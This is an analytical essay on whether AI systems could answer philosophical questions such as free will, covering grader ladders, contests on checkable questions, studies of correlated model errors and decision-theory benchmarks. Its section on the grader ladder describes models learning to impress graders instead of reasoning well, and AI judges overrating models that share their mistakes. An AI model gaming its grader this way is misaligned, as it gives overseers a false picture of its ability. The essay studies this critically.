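An AI that has never felt pain might also be unable to see that pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that models trained on human writing already agree that pointless agony is bad, and that developers could build conscious AI for moral reflection if consciousness proved necessary. The first answer shows that a model can reproduce a human judgment, but not that it can correct one. The second would require developers to know which systems are conscious, which philosophers still dispute.

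### A ladder of graders

People are generally better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Many readers can tell that Parfit's work is excellent, though few of them could have written it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" that would exploit this difference repeatedly:

1. Philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers favour.
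2. Developers modify the systems to earn better grades, until they are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, and developers use the grades to improve it.
4. Each generation grades its successor in the same way, for as long as graders can recognise work better than their own.

The ladder depends on graders being able to separate good reasoning from conclusions they like. Cooper and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that people can. Four people rated 52 critiques of argumentative texts, and two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, under instructions not to give way merely because others disagreed, and resolved most of their large disagreements. In one case, they largely agreed on a critique's strength while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true.

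The raters had more trouble with critiques that described an imagined case and appealed to the reader's intuitions. They tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but their own intuitions still influenced their ratings. These intuitions caused less disagreement than differences over what a text meant, though a group with more varied views might have disagreed more. Philosophers argue about free will largely using imagined cases of this kind.

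If each generation of systems grades the next, even a small bias could grow. Suppose the philosophers who grade the first systems unknowingly give slightly higher marks to essays that defend compatibilism. Those systems become a little more compatibilist, then grade their successors with that bias plus any they have acquired themselves. The grading has no fixed standard after the philosophers stop, unlike in mathematics, where a proof checker applies the same rules to every generation and so keeps catching the same mistakes.

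A system may also learn to impress its grader instead of reasoning well. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise. He thinks it can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what a user wants. This is one person's impression of one model, but learning to impress the grader is the fault that would harm the ladder most.

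The first people to grade AI systems' philosophy may also change their standards. The three-year study of philosophers' opinions of AI had only 16 participants, but Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* that they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking as they came to recognise the systems' formal competence. They may have been protecting their subject from a competitor, or they may have discovered what they valued in philosophy only after seeing fluent work that lacked it. In the second case, early grades would have rewarded the wrong things.

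Models can, it seems, be taught what experts like. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested whether reward models, which score other models' outputs, could predict which of two research ideas a scientist would prefer. The best existing one did little better than guessing. After training on scientists' own ratings, a fairly small model exceeded 61%, the rate at which the scientists agreed with one another. AI may therefore be able to learn philosophers' taste, but this leaves open whether that taste leads towards the truth.

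Bentham's Bulldog accepts that greater philosophical skill might lead to several different views, because the ideal Kantian philosopher may be exactly as good as the ideal utilitarian, but replies that a sufficiently competent philosopher may be able to see which moral theory is true, just as a sufficiently competent biologist can see that evolution is true. But biologists could check their theories against fossils, breeding experiments and, later, DNA. The comparison is convincing only to someone who already thinks that philosophical skill can succeed without such checks.

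### A contest on checkable questions

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, has proposed a plan that makes more use of outside checks. Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning different rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions a great deal and another hardly at all. They might also differ in how much they value simplicity, or in whether they trust judgments about particular cases more than general principles.
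2. The AIs compete on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. People ask the winners the questions that nobody can check, and might combine the answers of several winners to reduce the effect of any one system's quirks.

The contest can distinguish between two rules only if they give different results on the checkable questions. Suppose three AIs answer 1,000 such questions and then say whether Clara acted freely. The results below are invented.

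| Rule for forming beliefs | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Did Clara act freely? |
|---|---|---|
| When a principle conflicts with a firm judgment about a case, keep the judgment | 940 | Yes |
| When a principle conflicts with a firm judgment about a case, keep the principle | 940 | No |
| Believe whatever most people believe | 610 | Yes |

The contest gives a good reason to ignore the third AI, but not to prefer either of the other two. Those two may have scored equally well because they had plenty of data and proofs to correct them whenever their rules led to mistakes. They have no data or proofs to correct them in Clara's case, where the answer depends on which rule they use.

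A contest might favour one of the two rules if it included harder questions. In the nineteenth century, for example, many mathematicians thought that a continuous curve must be smooth at most points, until Karl Weierstrass described one that is smooth nowhere. An AI that trusted intuitions less might have avoided their mistake. But that would not show that people should distrust the intuition that agony is bad. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best for other questions, and that in ethics a reasoner may need to start with the right intuitions.

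Developers could make the contest more relevant by including questions that used to be philosophical. They might train the AIs only on texts from before 1930, ask what it means to calculate something by following rules, and see which came closest to the definitions that Church and Turing later gave. However, there are few such questions, and the problem of free will may lack whatever made them answerable.

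Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to see what could assure us that any AI had the right answers in philosophy if we couldn't trust one whose methods had beaten all others on every checkable subject. That may be true, and the plan would at least eliminate rules that do badly everywhere. But even if success on checkable subjects is the best available reason to trust an AI's philosophical answers, it could still be a poor reason.

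### Wei Dai's doubts

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), is less hopeful. Dai thinks that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and at first saw only three ways for AI to manage it:

- People solve the important problems in advance and program in the answers.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
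- AI learns to do philosophy from human beings, or from simulations of them.

Others later suggested two ways to gain time. Humanity could halt technological progress and reflect for thousands or millions of years, or AI could remain under its users' control and protect those who cared about philosophy while they kept working on it.

Dai expects something to go wrong on each of these routes. The second, for instance, requires working out what makes philosophical reasoning good, which is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time they build human-level AI, Dai doubts that the AI will help much. Both the ladder and Shulman's plan avoid this problem by trying to produce good philosophical reasoning without first understanding it. Dai is also concerned that an AI needs to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and neither plan removes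 this concern. A proof checker does this for mathematics. If philosophers can be persuaded by bad arguments, an AI that learns from their grades may get better at persuading them.

Dai also thinks that companies may neglect philosophical ability because customers will pay more for technical ability. This would make AI worse at philosophy than at engineering even if the two were equally easy to teach.

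One reader objected that a list of the only possible routes shows a lack of imagination. Dai answered that the list was never meant to be complete, but that finding only difficult routes after years of searching is still some evidence of difficulty. Another reader suggested that AI might narrow the gap between technical and philosophical progress, because people are already good at technology but only just capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them in philosophy. That reader admitted the intuition was fragile, and results in mathematics since then fit Dai's expectation better.

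### How well models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues tested whether more capable models are better judges of philosophical arguments. They gathered 951 critiques of 442 argumentative texts on subjects including ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness and strength, and then gave it an overall score. Models scored the same critiques without seeing the human ratings.

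In one text, the author claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who rejects all moral claims could accept it. Claude Opus 4 called the critique excellent and gave it 0.9. The better objection is to the second premise, since anyone who calls all of her beliefs true also endorses her moral beliefs.

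Models that were more capable in general tended to do better. The main measure was how often a model ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the human rater considered further apart. Random scores gave an error of 0.173, compared with 0.158 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best. This is evidence that some philosophical skill comes with general ability.

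Longer reasoning made much less difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, where one model in each pair reasoned at length before answering. The reasoning model did slightly better in six pairs, slightly worse in three and the same in one, but no difference exceeded the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and computer code, and that it doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. If they are right, this is a clear case of skill on checkable questions failing to carry over.

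The full ranking makes this less certain. OpenAI trained o3-pro and o3 to reason at length, and both were among the four best models. They did much better than the company's GPT-4.1, which answers without such reasoning, though the models may also differ in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also found that models reasoned more thoroughly when the prompt included worked examples, and then avoided some of their mistakes, so the models may have had more ability than they showed.

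This test ranks models by how closely they agree with Emery Cooper, who supplied 946 of the 1,458 human ratings. Her colleagues agreed with her more closely than GPT-5 did. On a broader measure of disagreement, Oesterheld differed from her by 0.139 on the critiques they had both rated, while GPT-5 differed by 0.208. A model could also have scored well without following the arguments, because the team's long critiques were almost always strong and the model-written ones were mostly weak.

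The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. Developers have since released much more capable models, and these results can't show whether they are better judges.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested more recent models on a related skill. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the models then had to pick which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. As in philosophy, choosing between untried proposals requires judgment that no proof or experiment has yet corrected, although someone could partly check a proposal by carrying it out.

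Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match it on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, though both were among the best models at general tasks.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. It represents about 55 correct choices. Guessing would produce 46 on average, and 55 or more about one time in 25. With so many models taking the test, one could easily have done that well by guessing. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each proposal answers it.

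The human figure also overstates how often researchers agree. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only about 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this rate by having researchers discuss the proposals with a partner and revise their scores, and by keeping only the pairs of proposals on which researchers were confident and saw a large difference. The models therefore did worse than experts on the cases where experts agree most. On the other cases, there may have been little expert agreement for a model to match.

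The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are some evidence against the idea that good judgment comes automatically with general ability. But each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, too wide for firm comparisons between models. Baig and colleagues published their results in August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results don't cover that model.

### Listing what matters

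*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports more favourable results for moral reasoning. It re-examines MoReBench, a test for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover. When models discussed a dilemma, even the best covered only about 70% of these points. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had been trying to list every relevant point and the models had not, so they gave the models the philosophers' task. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points.

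The models also found points that the philosophers had left out. On 100 dilemmas chosen because the models seemed to have missed the most points from the philosophers' lists, 11 models still produced more than twice as many unmatched points as the philosophers did. These counts relied partly on other AI models to decide which points matched, and an additional point isn't always a good one. Still, a reasoner that overlooks less would be valuable in a dispute where people have forgotten something important.

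Much weaker models did nearly as well. LLaMA 3.2 3B, small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Listing moral considerations therefore seems to need little reasoning ability, perhaps because human writing is full of them. In most longstanding disputes, the parties already know the considerations. Ada and Ben could write identical lists about Parfit's populations and still disagree about which population is better. Zhu and Lazar regard weighing considerations and recommending an action as more advanced than identifying them, and claim only partial support for the view that models can make reasonable recommendations.

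The study's newest models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are from earlier in 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

### Attempts under way

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building an AI system for philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes their prototype, Pensatura, which divides a question among many AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments, raise objections or put together an answer. The system stores each argument with its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and a later inquiry can challenge the premises or that claim. It uses Lean to check arguments it has translated into formal logic, and it has a component for estimating probabilities.

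Pensatura currently deals with philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give to an AI system that helped design the tests used to assess it. Clay and Ontiveros want to extend it to other subjects and offer "philosophy on demand" to people with decisions to make. Pensatura already processes around 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and Clay expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. This is the expensive, machine-driven philosophy that Strohmaier predicts.

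The design suits a shortage of labour, because the system can track far more arguments than a person can and never has to start again from nothing. Lean can confirm that a conclusion about Clara follows from certain premises, but not that the premises are true. Clay asks philosophers to help work out what would make the system's philosophy a success, which suggests that its builders have not yet settled this. Weinberg, who introduced Clay's post on Daily Nous, calls the system an interesting experiment but doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers.

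The AI Philosophy Competition will give a broader picture of what such systems can do. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to write most of each essay, but people could give it some guidance, so a winning essay may owe much of its quality to a skilful human. The organisers are offering $6,000 in prizes for the three best essays and $5,000 for creative methods. The judges' decisions, due at the end of January 2027, will show which essays philosophers admire, but they would be more informative if the judges also revealed which conclusions they accept. If the judges gave first prize to an essay whose conclusion most of them reject, that would be good evidence that philosophers can grade an essay's reasoning separately from whether they agree with its conclusion, as the ladder requires.

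## Whether agreement among AI systems would show insight or shared training

Nobody can check a single AI system's answer about free will, but people could ask many systems and see whether they agree. When ten strangers report a fire on the same street, there is probably a fire if they noticed it independently, but their reports are worth little more than a newspaper's if they all read about it there. Agreement among AI systems would likewise add little evidence if it came from shared training.

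One test of whether agreement among AI systems shows insight is whether they would still have agreed if their answer had been false. Mathematicians agree that there are infinitely many primes, and most of them first heard it from a teacher, but a false claim would hardly have survived two thousand years of people checking the proof. No comparable check would stop a false answer about free will from spreading through a generation of AI systems.

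An anti-realist about blame could attribute such agreement to the attitudes that developers taught the systems. The agreement could also be partly verbal, because systems that learned English from the same texts might all say that Clara acted freely only because they use "free" in the same way.

### The answers models give

Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave a variety of AI models the 2020 PhilPapers survey and found that they often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him, since companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having quite different outlooks.

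The models' answers sometimes differed from what most philosophers think. For example, they favoured vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat, and reasons over value as the basic normative concept. Their answers tended to fit two clusters of belief that Freeborn calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist". Bayesian rationalists model good thinking on probability theory, and effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Both groups write a great deal online, much of it about AI.

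Freeborn suggests that the models' answers may come from their training data and from system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything. He is wary of calling the answers beliefs, because models often role-play and may change their answers under pressure.

In an informal trial, five older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, all chose compatibilism, physicalism and moral realism. Five philosophers drawn at random from the 2020 survey would all favour compatibilism about 7% of the time, physicalism about 4% and moral realism about 9%.

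Each of those unanimous answers is also the most popular one among philosophers. The five models could agree because they have real insight and the popular answers are right, or because each model gives the answer its training data makes most likely. In the second case, a 59% majority for compatibilism among philosophers would be enough to make all five models answer "compatibilism".

Models differ on some subjects, but these differences may also come from training. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which models tended to adopt the ideological perspectives of the companies and countries that built them. A disagreement between an American and a Chinese model therefore need not mean that either has reasoned more carefully about the question.

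### Imitations of philosophers

Models also produce too much agreement when they simulate other people. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialities and where they took their doctorates, and asked the models to answer the survey as each philosopher would.

Shi and Haupt scored every answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured how much the answers to each question varied. The average variance was 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the AI imitations, so the real philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it played.

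The models also exaggerated what specialists have in common. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the imitations, the average gap was 69 points.

This experiment tests imitation, so it doesn't show how the models would answer when not imitating anyone. It probably also overstates the problem, because Shi and Haupt used a setting that makes a model give its likeliest answer every time. If 59% of the philosophers are compatibilists and their profiles contain no clue about which ones, a model that answers "compatibilist" for all 277 will be right 59% of the time, while one that gives that answer for a random 59% of them will be right only about 52% of the time. Uniform answers are therefore the more accurate guess, and a model can give them even if it represents philosophers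 as divided.

The real philosophers had also left 81% of the answers blank. If they mostly skipped questions they had no firm view on, their remaining answers would vary more than a full set. Still, when Shi and Haupt trained one small model further on philosophers' survey answers, its imitations became less varied, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher.

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a model imitate more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science answering questions about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things too small to see. On average, the imitations' answers differed from the real ones by only a few percent, but each imitation's views were more coherent than a real person's. The model had smoothed out the odd combinations of views that real people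 hold, so someone who staged a debate among a thousand simulated philosophers might mistake this coherence for a sign of good reasoning.

### Counting independent judges

Statisticians can estimate how much a group's agreement is worth when its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity, with errors that are typically the same size. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

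If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent judges has an error variance of v/n. When the errors correlate, the variance of the average is larger:

variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

To find how many independent judges would be equally precise, set this equal to v/m and solve for m:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 25 models with r = 0.5, the effective number is 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.5), or about 1.9, so the 25 models are equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more models would barely increase this number, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

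A unanimous verdict is much stronger evidence when it comes from many independent judges than when it comes from a few. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If 25 independent judges all say yes, the odds that they are right are more than a billion to one. If there are only two such judges and both say yes, the odds are about 5 to 1.

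In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

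An "error" in this test is a departure from the human majority, so the nine models may sometimes have been right together when the annotators were wrong. That can't explain the whole result, because Kohli found a similar correlation (0.44) on another task whose correct answers did not depend on a vote.

Larger panels do little better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models counted as between 2.0 and 2.2 judges on the same kind of measure. The number depends on what the panel is for. When they measured how closely the spread of the models' answers matched the spread of people's answers, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 independent human answers.

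A panel can still be useful when it is equivalent to only a few independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shopping. They were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel, however, did no better than its best member.

Models seem to share even more of their errors when they predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable because surprising events mislead human and AI forecasters alike, but human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

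| Average correlation between errors | What 25 judges are worth | The most that any number of judges could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent judges) | 25 | No limit |
| 0.1 (low end for human forecasters) | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 (high end for human forecasters) | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.39 (nine models judging sentences) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.77 (three models forecasting events) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

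Nobody can calculate r for free will, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, because models would also agree completely if they all answered correctly. Any estimate has to come from questions with checkable answers, and it may be too low for free will, because developers can find and correct shared mistakes about sentences or forecasts in a way that they can't for free will.

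### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much the same public writing, in similar ways, and sometimes use one model's output to train another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time.

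Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, better AI systems will make fewer mistakes but will be more likely to share the ones they make.

The questions themselves may explain part of this pattern. Weak models make all sorts of mistakes, while strong ones may fail mainly on hard questions with one very tempting wrong answer. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, the best models may also all give the true answer and be marked wrong.

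Kim and colleagues also had some models judge others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. This is a problem for the ladder of graders that Bentham's Bulldog proposes.

Shared graders may also make models more alike. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured how closely the scores of 13 AI judges agreed on several collections of text. The average correlation between judges was 0.49 on two collections that people had rated and 0.71 on one that GPT-4 had rated. The paper suggests that the judges had been trained on standards similar to GPT-4's. The collections may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that models learn to agree with a common grader.

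### Newcomb's problem and more capable models

Agreement among models would be stronger evidence of insight if they moved towards one view as they became better reasoners. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* found little sign of this in older results. It concluded that more capable models mostly picked up their training faster, and that capability had no strong separate effect on their opinions.

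Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found a clearer trend in 2024, using Newcomb's problem and others like it. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, which means taking only the closed box.

The researchers' test, DTBench, can measure skill separately from opinion. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Models that did better on the first set were more likely to give evidential answers on the second.

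Newer models have continued the trend. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* cites a trial from June 2025 in which every model took one box, and repeats it with models from early 2026. The newer models also took one box, and they gave one third as the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Across all the models tested on DTBench, the correlation between skill and evidential attitudes is now about 0.8.

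Decision theorists, by contrast, favour taking both boxes by a larger majority than other philosophers do. So the people who have studied these problems most and the models that handle them best tend to give opposite answers. If there is a correct answer, at least one of these groups is a poor guide to it.

The models' answers may reflect an insight that the decision theorists missed. Oesterheld and colleagues also considered that all models might share the same slight bias, with more capable models just better at working out which answer fits it. To test this, they looked at groups of questions, each about a single scenario. Even among models that understood a scenario equally well, those with more general ability were more likely to favour the evidential answer. This is evidence against the shared-bias explanation, but more capable models may also have been trained differently.

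Other results suggest that training matters a good deal. The correlation between skill and evidential attitudes is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. If reasoning alone produced the trend, there would be no obvious reason for its strength to differ between companies, though with so few models some of the difference could be chance.

When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. On this theory, you should choose as if you were setting the policy for everyone who reasons exactly as you do. Its supporters have argued for it mostly on LessWrong, an online forum popular with Bayesian rationalists, and few academic philosophers defend it. It seems more likely that the two companies' models both learned the theory from this forum than that they independently discovered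 that it is correct.

Researchers have also changed a model's view without giving it any new argument. They trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. Two copies that cooperate get 1 point each, and two that defect get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Whatever the opponent does, defecting scores one point more than cooperating. The training therefore rewarded defection, even though the copies score less when they all defect than when they all cooperate.

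Causal decision theory recommends defecting in this game. After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from the evidential side to the causal side, and two switched the other way. If every developer had trained its models on games like this, the models might all have moved towards causal decision theory, and an outsider might have thought they had discovered that it was correct.

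### Tests that could separate insight from training

The most direct test is to change the training and see whether the answer changes. Suppose developers train four equally capable models, two without any compatibilist philosophy and two without any libertarian philosophy. In each pair, compatibilists grade one model's philosophical work and libertarians grade the other's. The developers then ask all four whether Clara acted freely, assuming determinism is true.

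| Philosophy left out | Graders | Answer if the texts decide it | Answer if the graders decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilist | Compatibilists | Not free | Free |
| Compatibilist | Libertarians | Not free | Not free |
| Libertarian | Compatibilists | Free | Free |
| Libertarian | Libertarians | Free | Not free |

If all four models gave the same answer, neither the philosophical texts nor the graders could fully explain the agreement. It might reflect insight, but it might also come from training on many of the same novels, newspapers and court reports, in which people blame thieves without asking about determinism. Developers could remove those texts too, though a model trained on nothing about blame might not understand the question.

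This experiment would be expensive because developers would have to train large models from scratch. A cheaper option is to choose existing models that differ as much as possible. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two members of a small panel could make its errors 25% to 56% more diverse and slightly improve its accuracy. The models they removed were among the most accurate, and the replacements were individually weaker but made different mistakes.

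Testers can also reword a question or challenge the answer. In one informal test, Claude Fable chose both boxes when asked about Newcomb's problem in the ordinary way, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Its first answer seems to have come partly from deference to philosophers, so it shouldn't count as independent support for taking both.

However, a stable answer may still be a mistake that the models share. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, and the correlation between their errors stayed at about 0.39 or 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

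A model with insight should revise its position in response to a good argument but not a bad one. To test this, a logician could write two equally long and confident objections to compatibilism and hide a fallacy in one of them. A model that accepts both objections is too easily swayed, while one that rejects both may only be repeating what it learned in training. This would test how well the model follows arguments, but not whether it can tell which premises are true.

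New arguments from AI systems would be better evidence of insight than agreement on a conclusion. A model could have copied from its training texts the view that an act can be free even if it was determined, but not an argument that nobody had made before. Such an argument would count for more if it convinced libertarians about free will, especially AI systems whose training texts and graders had favoured libertarianism, because they would start with reasons to resist it.

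A persuasive system might win converts with a bad argument, so testers should have it write the best new case it can for each side. If it converted many libertarians to compatibilism but hardly any compatibilists to libertarianism, persuasive skill alone would not explain the difference. Testers would also need to check that the compatibilists weren't simply more stubborn, perhaps by seeing how readily each group gives up other views.

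### Human philosophers also have teachers

Defenders of AI systems can reply that training shapes human philosophers too. G. A. Cohen observed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and other truths, while those who studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, mostly rejected it. Cohen, who had studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction, realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

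The reply is fair, but it lowers confidence in philosophers more than it raises confidence in AI. If thousands of philosophers learn from the same few departments and journals, the 59% majority for compatibilism is also much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

The problem may still be worse for AI systems. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, far below the models' 0.39. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing answers at random from everyone's pooled responses, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The annotators also weren't philosophers, so the estimate may not apply to philosophers, especially those who shared a supervisor.

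Philosophers have some sources of independence that today's models lack. They grow up in different families, religions and languages before they read any philosophy, and they have their own experience of making choices and being blamed. They also still disagree about free will after their training, so the training can't be forcing a single answer on all of them.

Learning something from a teacher doesn't rule out understanding it. A student may hear from her teacher that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 cents, then do the sum and see why. If the teacher had said 10 cents, the student could have found the mistake the same way. A model that learned compatibilism from its training texts might likewise come to understand good reasons for it, but neither the model nor a human student has an equally simple way to check whether those texts were wrong.

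Some philosophers reject what their teachers taught them, which suggests that they can do more than repeat their training. An AI model would provide comparable evidence if it rejected a view that both its training texts and its graders favoured, and gave reasons that convinced models with different training. The trend on Newcomb's problem does not meet this standard, because the models disagree with most decision theorists but may only be repeating the view favoured on LessWrong.

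## Whether people could recognise a correct answer

Suppose an AI system has correctly worked out that Clara acted freely when she stole the bicycle, even though the past had fixed her choice. It reached this answer through insight, not by repeating its training texts. People who have argued about free will for years have already heard this answer many times, and they would need a new reason to believe it.

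### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians accept the Riemann hypothesis because Lean has checked a proof that nobody can explain from beginning to end.

The philosopher Allen Stairs (2008), in *Could a big computer solve a philosophy problem?*, compares the free will problem with the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1970s with a computer, and no human could check all the work. Stairs allows that if everyone agreed that the free will problem came down to whether one enormous logical argument was valid, a computer could settle it. People would then have strong evidence for an answer whose details they couldn't follow.

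He doubts that the problem has this form, because people disagree about it "more or less all the way down", including about whether it matters that someone could have done otherwise. He also expects a solution that depends on intricate logical detail to be fragile, because the concepts involved are fuzzy and the solution might fail if someone understood "could" a little differently.

A checker can confirm that an argument is valid, which means that its premises can't all be true if its conclusion is false. For a reasonable person, this puts a limit on two probabilities:

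P(all the premises are true) + P(the conclusion is false) ≤ 1

Suppose a libertarian reads the system's premises and thinks it 80% likely that they are all true. She is also 90% sure that Clara did not act freely. If the argument is valid, both can't be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Hers add up to 1.7, so once she learns that the argument is valid, she has to either accept that Clara acted freely or decide that the premises are less believable than they looked. Checking the argument's validity doesn't settle which she should do. Mathematicians did not face this choice over the Riemann hypothesis, because hardly any of them were more confident that it was false than that their axioms were true.

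### Trusting the system's record

People reasonably believe many things that they can't check for themselves, such as a doctor's diagnosis. If an AI system had surpassed the experts in every subject where people could test it, it would seem strange to give no weight to its opinion on free will.

Philosophers rarely defer to one another. Few compatibilists would say they hold the view because David Lewis did. But this may be only because philosophers can't agree on which of them are the most reliable, and they might defer to a system that was far better than all of them at everything else.

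How much a system's verdict should change people's views depends on how likely they think its skill is to carry over to philosophy. Suppose Mira gives compatibilism a probability of 80% and Tom gives it 20%. Both think there is a 50% chance that the skill carries over, in which case the system gets 95% of such questions right. Otherwise it does no better than chance. The system then answers that compatibilism is true.

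| Claim | Mira before | Mira after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism is true | 80% | 91% | 20% | 40% |
| The system's skill carries over to philosophy | 50% | 61% | 50% | 32% |

Both become more confident in compatibilism, but Tom still thinks it is probably false. They now also disagree about the system, because Mira takes its verdict as a sign of skill and Tom takes it as a sign of error. If both had been certain from the start that the skill carried over, Mira would have ended up 99% confident in compatibilism and Tom 83%.

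Deferring to the system could therefore nearly end the dispute, but only if people first agreed that it was reliable in philosophy. A strong record in mathematics might not persuade them, for the same reasons that winning a contest on checkable questions might not.

### Answers without understanding

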